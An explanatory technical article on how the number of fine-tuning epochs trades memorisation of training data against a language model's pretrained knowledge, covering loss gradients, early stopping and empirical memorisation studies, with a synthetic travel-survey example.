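# How the number of fine-tuning epochs trades memorisation against retained pretrained knowledge in language models

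## What is fine-tuning depth, and what does it trade?

Fine-tuning depth is how far additional training has moved a pretrained language model towards a particular set of examples. Developers usually set it through the number of epochs, which are complete passes over those examples. The model keeps most of the expectations about text that it learned from a very large corpus after a few passes, but after many passes the new examples dominate what it writes. The choice matters most for small datasets, where extra passes take little compute and the model sees each example many times.

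### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, a program runs the network over a huge body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained the first GPT model this way on more than 7,000 unpublished books.

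A model's pretrained prior is the set of probabilities it assigns at the end of pretraining. These reflect grammar and spelling, but also much about the world. For example, after a sentence about a six-year-old, the model gives "goes to school" a far higher probability than "drives to work", although nobody wrote that rule down.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a much smaller set of example outputs, usually paired with prompts. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, the negative log-likelihood, which is also the cross-entropy loss:

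$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}\ln p_\theta\big(y_{i,k} \,\big|\, x_i,\; y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,k-1}\big)$$

Here x_i is the prompt of example i, y_{i,k} is the token at position k of its output, and p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives that token, given the prompt and the output tokens before it. The inner sum runs over the K_i tokens of one output, and the outer sum, divided by N, averages over the N examples. A token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. This is the pretraining loss with the prompt's tokens left out of the sum, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so fine-tuning changes the data far more than it changes the procedure.

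Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Radford and colleagues' model reached 18.4 on its book corpus, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at each step.

In each training update, the program computes the loss on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales the shift. With 1,000 examples and batches of 32, an epoch is about 31 updates. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and compare them on held-out data (examples kept out of training). Held-out data used to choose between checkpoints is often called a validation or development set.

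### What sets the depth

This sense of "fine-tuning depth" comes from *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2025), which defines it by the number of training epochs. This is a convenient shorthand because the epoch count is the setting people change most often, but other settings also affect how far fine-tuning moves a model. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests fine-tuning the same one-billion-parameter model on the same data, for the same number of epochs, at learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6 and 5e-5, and looking for the rate at which it first answers cleanly and the rate at which it overfits and produces "template-shaped slop".

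The effect of an epoch count also depends on dataset size. Ten epochs over 1,000 examples take as many updates as one epoch over 10,000, but the model sees each example ten times instead of once. An epoch count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and the number of examples. Researchers can measure more directly how much fine-tuning changes a model. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) plots the straight-line distance between a model's weights and their starting values during training. Other researchers compare the model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning, often with the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

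Fine-tuning depth here means the number of training epochs, not the number of layers trained. Some papers use the phrase for layers instead. For example, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (2025), a study of the image-recognition network YOLOv8, varies "fine-tuning depth" by unfreezing more or fewer of the network's layers, and trains every version for the same 100 epochs.

### The trade-off in one case

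A transport agency may have a few thousand records from a household travel survey but need a much larger synthetic population for a traffic simulation. Lim and colleagues worked on a task of this kind. They turned each record into short sentences, one for each attribute, such as age group, type of work or car ownership. A developer can fine-tune a small language model on such sentences, sample new ones from it and convert them into table rows.

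Without fine-tuning, the model produces ordinary prose that no parser can use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same starting point for a chat model, which at step 0 rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers, and after a few hundred updates gives concise answers that stop where they should. A survey model that has made too few passes is somewhere between those states. Some of its records lack an attribute or contain an occupation that is not on the survey's list. Others are well formed but describe an impossible person, such as a six-year-old who owns a car. The malformed records are easy to handle, because a filter can check each value against the list and the program can sample again. The same filter misses the six-year-old car owner, because the age and the car are each allowed values. Statisticians call such an impossible combination a structural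 zero.

More passes reduce both kinds of error. If the developer keeps going, though, the model increasingly reproduces the few thousand people already in the file. A copied record passes every check of form and plausibility, but it is useless to the agency, which already has it, and may be harmful if the respondent was promised confidentiality. The model also stops producing people like the 78-year-old who lives alone in a village and cycles to a part-time job. The region surely contains someone like that, but a small survey can easily miss them. A combination that is possible in the population but absent from the sample is called a sampling zero. The pretrained model gave this combination some probability, but nothing in the fine-tuning data keeps that probability from falling. Lim and colleagues found that their own model produced more valid records but less variety as the number of epochs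 increased.

On the same trade-off, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends adding one or two epochs if the model does not follow the training data closely enough, and removing one or two if its output is less diverse than expected. More epochs are more often needed for tasks with a single ideal answer, such as classification, and fewer for tasks with many good answers. This advice is hard to apply to the survey generator, which has to learn one correct format but can fill it with thousands of different right answers.

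### Memorisation, overfitting and forgetting

Copying survey records is an example of memorisation, the ability to reproduce specific training examples. Memorisation, overfitting and forgetting are separate effects that each need their own test data, though discussions of long fine-tuning often confuse them.

Memorisation is measured on the training examples. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, count a token as memorised if the model ranks it highest given the text before it. They call this exact memorisation. This test is lenient, because a fluent model will also predict many tokens correctly in text it was not trained on. Stricter definitions require the model to produce a whole training string when prompted with the words that preceded it.

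Overfitting shows up on held-out examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Tirumala and colleagues date its start to the first epoch when validation perplexity rises. Forgetting is a loss of performance or probability on material the model handled before fine-tuning. Detecting it requires testing the old abilities again, because neither the training set nor held-out data of the same kind will reveal it.

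The survey model can show each effect without the other two:

- Suppose every record carries a household serial number. After three passes the model completes one family's number from the rest of its record, while it predicts held-out records better than before and answers general questions as well as it ever did. That is memorisation alone.
- Suppose the sample happens to include too many taxi drivers. A few passes push the probability of that job too high and the loss on held-out records rises, yet the model cannot recite any single record and its general abilities are intact. That is overfitting alone.
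- Suppose the agency instead has several million records with no serial numbers, and trains on each of them once. The model can recite none of them and its predictions on held-out records improve to the end, but it no longer answers general questions. That is forgetting alone.

A language model can memorise training data before it begins to overfit. Tirumala and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a benchmark of about 103 million tokens, and recorded how much of the training set each had memorised before its validation perplexity first rose. The larger models had generally memorised more by that point. A developer who stops training when validation perplexity is lowest therefore cannot assume that the model has not memorised its data. The experiments covered pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and they are better evidence for the distinction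 between memorisation and overfitting than for any particular speed of memorisation.

### How few epochs became the default

The habit of fine-tuning for about three epochs goes back to 2018. Radford and colleagues pretrained their model for 100 epochs, then found that three epochs of fine-tuning were "sufficient for most cases". *BERT* (2018), the paper on Google's widely copied language-understanding model, recommends two, three or four epochs, with a batch size of 16 or 32 and one of three learning rates. Because each run was quick, the paper advises trying all eighteen combinations and keeping the best on the development set. It also reports that datasets with more than 100,000 labelled examples were far less sensitive to these settings than small ones.

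Most of these early tasks were classification, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a review is positive. The fine-tuned model produced only a label, so it could not copy training text or lose variety in its writing. The recipe was based on accuracy on such tasks, and people later applied it to models that generate text.

Two papers soon challenged the low default, even for classification. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* cut several datasets down to 1,000 examples, where three epochs amount to only 96 updates, and tried between 200 and 3,200 updates instead. Longer training usually improved accuracy and stability. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) recommends training on small datasets for 20 epochs, at a low learning rate, until the training loss is almost zero. Even so, a low default remained in use. In a thread on OpenAI's developer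 forum, *How many Epochs for fine-tunes?*, a user quotes documentation that set the number of epochs to 4 unless the customer changed it, and adds that doubling or tripling that number sometimes improved accuracy.

For models that write text, the stronger challenge came from two papers in which held-out loss got worse while people liked the answers more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In the supervised stage, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The models overfitted after one epoch on a validation set drawn from different users than the training set. But further epochs raised both human preference ratings and the scores of a reward model, a separate network trained on human rankings to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI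 therefore chose its final supervised models by reward-model score.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human raters tended to prefer the result to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, but so did the quality of the answers as graded by ChatGPT. Because they had no automatic measure they could trust, Zhou and colleagues used 50 development prompts to pick checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, rather than always using the last one. Both this recipe and OpenAI's also used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, so their epoch counts may not suit training without it.

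Zhou and colleagues explain their result with what they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. On that view, a thousand examples are enough because the model has so little to learn from them. The hypothesis fits the ratings, but it does not explain why held-out loss should rise.

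A plausible reason is that the two numbers measure different things. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, each a single token, and each appears half the time in the held-out data. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If further training shifts the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05, the average loss rises to 1.52 and the perplexity to about 4.6. Both answers are still good, so a rater who reads one answer per prompt, as LIMA's raters did, would notice no decline. But the model has almost stopped giving one of them. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but for the survey agency it is the failure that too many epochs cause.

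## How does repeated training pull a model from its prior to its training set?

Each fine-tuning update raises the probability of the tokens in the training examples and lowers the probability of the alternatives. Over many epochs, these updates gradually replace the pretrained prior with the frequencies in the training set. The mathematics of a single token explains most of this, but it needs a correction because a network uses the same weights for every prompt.

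### One update on one token

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Take one context that occurs many times in the training data, and let f_j be the fraction of those occurrences in which token j comes next. The average cross-entropy loss at that context is

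$$L = -\sum_j f_j \ln p_j = \ln\sum_i e^{z_i} - \sum_j f_j z_j$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - f_j$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to token j's logit is p_j − f_j, the model's probability for the token minus its observed frequency in this context. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the same expression for a single correct label. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so a step of size η changes the logit of token j by η(f_j − p_j). The logit rises if the model underestimated the token's frequency and falls if it overestimated it. If a token never appears in this context, f_j is zero, and every step lowers its logit by η times its current probability.

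Here is one step of size 1 for a choice among three outputs, the last of which is missing from the sample:

| Output | Prior | Sample frequency | Change in logit | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | +0.1 | 52.7% |
| B | 30% | 40% | +0.1 | 31.6% |
| C | 20% | 0% | −0.2 | 15.6% |

The gradient is the same whether C is missing because it is a structural zero or a sampling zero. The step corrects a mistake in the prior in the first case, but removes something the pretrained model had right in the second.

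### The limit of many steps

Repeating the same step lowers C's probability to about 5.1% after 10 steps and 0.65% after 100. The fall slows because the push on C shrinks in proportion to its probability. C's probability never reaches zero, but the three probabilities approach the sample frequencies of 60%, 40% and 0%, a limit at which the prior has no influence.

Most long contexts occur only once in a text dataset, so the next-token frequencies are 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning this way, as cross-entropy against a one-hot target at each position.

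In the travel survey, every record begins in the same context, so the target for the first attribute is its distribution over the whole sample. By the last few attributes, the earlier ones often identify a single respondent, and the target is that person's answer. A model that matched all these targets would generate only the sampled records, each as often as it occurs in the file. Minimising the training loss therefore leads to copying, even when training has no fault, unless something stops the process or limits the model.

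Actual training runs move in this direction. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that over about 10 epochs of standard fine-tuning, at 178 steps per epoch, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, dropped markedly after each epoch. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute the reduced variety to two causes, neglect of patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting of what the model already knew, and they modify the loss function to counter both.

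### A counting model of epochs

A simpler calculation shows how the number of epochs enters. It is an illustration, not a theorem about neural networks. Let the prior be worth S imaginary observations, and let each epoch count the same n records once more. After k epochs, the probability of output x is

$$q(x) = \frac{S\cdot \text{prior}(x) + k\cdot \text{count}(x)}{S + k\,n}$$

With S = 100 and n = 50, the results are:

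| Epochs | Weight of the prior | Unseen output with a 2% prior | Output seen once, with a 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 67% | 1.33% | 0.73% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.33% | 1.68% |
| 40 | 5% | 0.10% | 1.91% |

For k = 1 this is a standard Bayesian update, which counts each record once. Training for ten epochs counts 50 people as if they were 500, which makes the model more confident in the sample without making the sample more representative. A sample of 500 different people would probably include about ten with an attribute that 2% of the population has, but ten copies of the same 50 people add no one new.

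Extra epochs can still help, because the prior may be wrong. To analyse how often two outputs of a model coincide, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define a fitted model's bias as its average output distribution, over many independent fits, minus the true distribution. Before fine-tuning, this bias is the pretrained distribution minus the true one. In the counting model, more epochs shrink the bias but add more of the sample's random error.

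If the true rate of some output is 4% and the prior is 2%, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 2.0 percentage points with no fine-tuning, 1.6 after one epoch, 2.3 after 10 and 2.6 after 40. With a worse prior of 0.5%, the error is lowest after about three epochs. Even in this simple model, the best number of epochs depends on how far the pretrained model was from the true rate.

In both the counting model and the softmax example, an unseen output's probability falls in the long run roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of training. The counting model divides the probabilities of all unseen outputs by the same factor, but gradient descent on separate logits lowers the logits fastest for the unseen outputs that the prior made most probable, and so gradually erases the prior's ranking among them.

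The number S represents everything that makes a model slow to change, including a low learning rate, but it has no direct counterpart in a network.

### Why unseen outputs can gain probability

Both calculations treat each context as separate from all the others. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that if a model worked this way, with its own logit for every pair of context and output, gradient training would not change the logits for any context missing from the data. Such a model could not forget anything about those contexts, but it could not generalise to them either.

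A real network computes the logits for all contexts from the same weights, so an update on one example changes its predictions elsewhere. Say the survey file contains a 74-year-old villager who cycles to a part-time job, but no 78-year-old who does. At both ages, the pretrained model assigns probabilities of 60% to the car, 30% to the bus and 10% to the bicycle. One step of size 1 on the 74-year-old's record changes the three logits by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, which raises the bicycle's probability to 31%. If half of each logit change carries over to a 78-year-old, the bicycle's probability at that age rises from 10% to 18%.

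How much carries over depends largely on pretraining. If the model has learned to represent the two ages similarly, training will change its predictions for both together. If its features are poor, training can raise the probability of an impossible combination in the same way.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a general formula for this effect. When a model takes one small step on input x_u with answer y_u, its log-probabilities at another input x_o change by approximately

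$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

- G is the gap between prediction and target on the trained example, the same p − f as before. It sets the direction and strength of the push.
- K measures how similar the two inputs are to this particular model. It multiplies the gradients of the logits at x_o by those at x_u, and is large when the same changes in the weights would affect both. Its usual name is the empirical neural tangent kernel. In the bicycle example, K was one half.
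- A subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, because raising all the logits equally would leave the probabilities as they were.

Ren and Sutherland first demonstrate the formula on handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but barely changes it for images of a 0.

### How other answers change over several epochs

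For language models, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. They used Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. The answers fell into four patterns:

| Answer to a training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
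|---|---|
| The answer in the training data | Rises throughout |
| Rephrasings of it, the rejected answer, a preferred answer from the test set, or an unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Random words, or the training answer with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |
| The training answer to a different prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly |

The second row matters most for choosing the number of epochs. A good rephrasing never appears in the training data, but its probability rises at first because the model treats it as similar to an answer that does appear. Further epochs on the same data then lower its probability. The simple softmax example doesn't show this initial rise, because the probability of an unseen output only falls there.

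The turning point also depends on how similar the text is to the training answers. Ren found that the probability of randomly generated English sentences, which are less similar, tended to start falling earlier than that of preferred answers from the test set.

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Training on an answer pulls up the probability of similar answers, but it also pushes down the probability of every answer except the one trained on, because the probabilities must sum to one. As the model becomes confident in the training answer, the gap G shrinks and the pull on similar answers weakens until the push dominates. The shuffled answers are good evidence for the push, since they contain exactly the right words and their probability still falls from the start.

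The rest of the explanation is less certain. At each position, the upward push on the correct token equals the combined downward push on all the others, so both shrink as the gap closes, and a smaller gap does not by itself make one outweigh the other. Early updates may instead mostly teach what all the answers share, such as tone and format, while later ones teach what distinguishes each training answer from its rephrasings. The curves are consistent with either explanation.

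The last row of the table may help explain some false statements by fine-tuned models. Training a model on the answer to one prompt partly carries over to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland hypothesise that a model may therefore answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. The experiment measured probabilities and did not count false statements.

Because weights are shared, fine-tuning can also damage abilities it was not meant to change. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, analyse this in a simplified setting where reasoning is a walk through a graph. Each node is a step of an argument, and a softmax gives the probability of each possible next node. The pretrained model has learned the routine moves between closely related steps but gives the few difficult moves very little probability. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions teaches the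 difficult moves, but it also updates the weights at every other node on the solution path. Uemura and Suzuki prove that this can overwrite what the model learned from earlier tasks.

The gradient formula explains why training changes the model's predictions even at a routine step. If ten moves are equally good and the model gives each a probability of 10%, training on a demonstration of one raises its logit by 0.9 and lowers the other nine by 0.1 each (again with a step size of 1). The model was making no mistake, but its logits change because the one-hot target assigns the other nine moves a probability of zero.

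### Early stopping as a pull towards the starting weights

Since the influence of the prior fades with training, stopping early preserves some of it. Statisticians call this implicit regularisation, because the training procedure constrains the solution without a penalty term in the loss. The clearest results are for linear regression. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compare gradient flow with ridge regression. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, here started from zero weights and stopped at time t. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

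Both methods recover only part of the ordinary least-squares fit, and the part depends on the direction in the data. If s is the variance of the inputs along some direction, the recovered fractions are

$$\text{gradient flow: } 1 - e^{-ts} \qquad\qquad \text{ridge: } \frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

Setting λ = 1/t makes gradient flow and ridge recover similar fractions of the fit along each direction. At t = 1, gradient flow recovers 98% along a direction with s = 4 and 10% along one with s = 0.1, while ridge recovers 80% and 9%. At t = 10, gradient flow recovers 63% along the weaker direction and ridge recovers 50%. Ali and colleagues prove that, with this matching, the expected squared error of gradient flow in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for any stopping time and any inputs. They also show that the weights at each stopping time exactly solve a penalised problem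 specific to that time, with a penalty that weakens as training continues.

A pretrained model does not start from zero. In a linear model this changes little, because one can subtract the starting predictions from the data and fit what remains. The pull is then towards the starting weights. The same reasoning extends to kernel regression, for which *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) gives the early-stopped solution from a zero start. With pretrained predictions f₀ and training targets y, the predictions on the training examples at time t become

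$$f_t = e^{-tK} f_0 + \left(I - e^{-tK}\right) y$$

where K is a matrix of similarities between the examples. This is a weighted average of the pretrained model and the data, like the counting model, but the weight on the pretrained part shrinks at a different rate for each pattern in the data. It shrinks quickly for patterns that many similar examples share, and slowly for the peculiarities of a single example. That is a reason to expect the survey model to learn the record format well before it can recite individual respondents.

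Two papers from 2026 bring this theory closer to language models. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) ask why a few epochs are usually enough. They prove that a sufficiently wide transformer, starting from pretrained weights, behaves like the pretrained function plus a kernel correction, so fine-tuning only has to learn the difference between the old function and the new one. If training stops at the right time, the squared error falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. The result assumes a regression task and does not give a specific number of epochs.

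*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how far training can move the weights from their starting values. In ordinary fine-tuning, this limit grows in proportion to training time. If the loss includes a penalty on that distance, the limit levels off. Stopping early or adding the penalty therefore keeps a model near its starting point, but only the penalty does so however long training continues.

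Much of this depends on squared loss, but language models use cross-entropy. With squared loss, training converges to a best fit at finite weights. With cross-entropy and a one-hot target, there is no such point, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows. The kernel can also change during training, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that a fixed kernel does not always describe ordinary fine-tuning. The factor of 1.69 therefore does not apply to a language model, although less training probably still leaves the model closer to its starting point.

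Two models with similar weights can also give very different probabilities to the same output. A small change in the weights can lower one logit by 3, which divides the probability of an already rare output by about 20. The regression results concern error on the task being learned, not how much the model forgets.

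## How quickly does a model memorise its fine-tuning data?

A language model can begin to reproduce its fine-tuning data within the first few epochs, often before its validation perplexity or task score reaches its best value. How much it reproduces depends on the text, the task and the model's size. Reported rates also depend on how researchers define memorisation, and two common definitions rank the same kinds of text in opposite orders.

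### Four measures of memorisation

The most common test checks whether the model can complete a training example word for word. A passage is k-extractable if the model generates it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A positive result is hard to dispute, because the model has produced the text. But the test misses copies with a single word changed, and passages that would appear only with random sampling or a longer prompt. It can also overcount, since the model may have been able to complete a famous quotation or a standard disclaimer before fine-tuning.

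A partial overlap score gives credit for output that nearly matches the training text. It is the percentage of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in the true continuation that also appear somewhere in the model's output. Suppose a survey record continues "works part time and cycles to the village shop", and the model writes "works part time and drives to the village shop". If each word is one token, the true text has six 4-grams, five 5-grams and four 6-grams. Only two of these 15 appear in the output ("works part time and" and "to the village shop"), so the score is 13%, whereas the exact test would record a failure. A 20-token passage with one wrong token in the middle scores 69%. Tirumala and colleagues use a still more lenient measure, the share of training tokens predicted correctly. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), this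 share rises mainly with the number of epochs.

Measures of overlap still undercount paraphrases. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives an example from medical case reports. The original sentence links kidney failure around birth to "maternal nimesulide use". An output that ends "maternal use of nimesulide" reveals the same fact but scores only 54% on Savine's measure, which divides the length of the longest shared run of words by the length of the passage.

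Membership inference tests whether someone who already has a text can tell that it was in the training set. Savine's attack divides the text's probability under the pretrained model by its probability under the fine-tuned model, and classifies the text as a training example if this ratio is low. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training example above a random held-out text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On versions of Llama 2 7B that Savine fine-tuned for three epochs on about 3,000 medical events, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.83, depending on which weights Savine trained. A high AUC does not show that anyone could extract the text, but AUCs can differ between models with similar validation perplexity. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a difference, with AUCs reaching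 more than 0.8 for methods such as LoRA but only 0.55 to 0.65 for P-tuning, which trains a prompt instead of the model's own weights.

None of these measures cleanly separates memory of one example from knowledge that many examples share. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, do this by comparing models that trained on an example with models that did not:

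$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the share of x's tokens that this model predicts correctly. If models predict 90% of a record's tokens after training on it and 85% otherwise, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.05, so they learned little from that record. The measure takes a lot of compute because an estimate from one pair of models is too noisy. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, for 60 epochs each, and found that memorisation grew steadily with the number of epochs. Because the measure is an average over hundreds of models, it cannot show what any one model will output.

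### Copying in the first epochs

The most direct evidence on speed comes from Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight models: four Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Mistral 7B. They trained for up to eight epochs on up to 5,000 samples from each of 11 datasets, covering classification, question answering, summarisation and general instructions. They ran each dataset both with the task's instruction in the prompt, which they call instruction tuning, and without it, which they call domain adaptation.

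After every epoch, the researchers prompted the model with 12, 16 or 20 tokens from its training samples and checked whether it produced the next 20 tokens exactly. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random passages. Prompts shorter than 12 tokens would often have matched several texts, and prompts longer than 20 would have ruled out many short samples.

Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best. Tirumala and colleagues had found a similar pattern in pretraining. Checkpoints chosen for the lowest validation perplexity had memorised the most, especially after instruction tuning. Those chosen for the best task score had memorised less, but their perplexity was considerably higher.

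Without any countermeasure, Pythia 2.8B memorised an average of 12.2% of samples across question answering, summarisation and instruction following. Pythia 12B averaged 21.8% and Llama 3 70B averaged 25.7%.

Rates are much lower after a single pass over a large dataset. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained models for one epoch on a million sequences of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model completed 50 tokens exactly from the 50 before them, and left out any sequence that the pretrained model could already complete. Results for Pythia 1.4B varied about three-hundredfold with the type of text:

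| Fine-tuning data | Memorised after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Company emails (Enron) | 4.59% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% |
| Computer code | 2.56% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.31% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| General web pages | 0.015% |

The single epoch, the longer passages and the exclusion of text the model already knew all make these rates lower than Slack and Al Moubayed's. But the email results show that a model can still copy its fine-tuning data after one epoch.

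Both studies found more memorisation in larger models. Borkar and colleagues estimate from five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the memorisation rate by about 2.5 for conversations, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for general web pages. Slack and Al Moubayed's rates for Pythia models rose by a factor of 1.8 between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, which is equivalent to about 2.5 per tenfold increase and so fits the lower end of that range. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest one did.

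Another way to measure how quickly a model memorises is to plant a secret in the training data and vary how often it appears. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) did this with made-up emails that each contained a four-digit code. They then ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the fine-tuned model assigned to them. In one experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, codes that appeared twice ranked well above chance, and the model could write out many of those that appeared four times.

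That result came from the mixed run, which also contained codes that appeared up to 64 times. When every planted code appeared only twice, the signal vanished. The model also sometimes retained a code that appeared a few times near the end of training better than one that appeared much more often earlier. There is therefore no fixed number of exposures at which a record becomes extractable.

### Why templated text comes first

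The emails and conversations in the table contain many repeated or formulaic passages, such as headers, disclaimers and stock requests. A model learns these first because each repetition trains it again to predict the same tokens in nearly the same context. If all 5,000 survey records contain the words "travels to work by", one epoch trains the model on that phrase 5,000 times, but only once on a job title that a single respondent holds.

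Exact tests of copying magnify this difference because the model must get every token right. Suppose a template fixes 17 of the 20 tokens in a passage, and the model has an independent 50% chance of ranking the correct token first at each of the other three. It will complete the whole passage 12.5% of the time. If it had the same 50% chance at all 20 tokens, it would complete the passage about one time in a million.

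To test the role of repetition, Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with unmemorised ones that looked equally easy to learn, based on their loss before fine-tuning and how much it fell after one trial update. They counted how often the 8-token runs in each continuation appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among mathematical web pages whose loss fell quickly, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the rest. Among conversations whose loss fell at a moderate rate, the medians were about 5,100 and 105.

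Enron was an exception, probably because almost all the emails share some short phrases. When Borkar and colleagues counted runs of 32 tokens instead, the memorised emails again had more overlap. They conclude that overlap with the pretraining data affects how easily a model learns a sequence, while repetition within the fine-tuning data affects whether the model then memorises it.

Slack and Al Moubayed found a similar pattern when they sorted phrases by subject. Models were most likely to memorise medical phrases, questions and lists of names. They memorised many of the medical phrases and questions within two epochs and retained them. The researchers suggest that these categories contain more repeated patterns than news or reviews do. This explanation is incomplete, because their summarisation datasets consist of news articles yet had high memorisation rates overall.

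Counterfactual memorisation, by contrast, tends to be lower for text with more near-duplicates. Among news articles with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score. Leaving one automatically written report on stock options out of training makes little difference to the model's performance on that report when the training set contains many others like it. The highest scores went to unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and foreign languages.

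The two rankings are compatible because one measures what a model can recite and the other measures what it learned from a single example. The survey agency needs the model to recite the template, which is harmless. The danger is that the model also fills in the template with one respondent's answers, and a high extraction rate alone does not show that it does.

### How the task changes memorisation

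An early comparison of tasks comes from Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, and prompted it with the opening tokens of 10,000 training inputs, usually 50 tokens each. A plagiarism detector then looked for exact copies, paraphrases and condensed versions of the remaining input text. The table shows the percentage of cases it flagged:

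| Task | Before fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summarisation | 13.98 | 14.12 | 14.32 | 22.33 | 22.32 |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.30 | 6.22 | 8.27 |
| Sentiment classification | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Question answering | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

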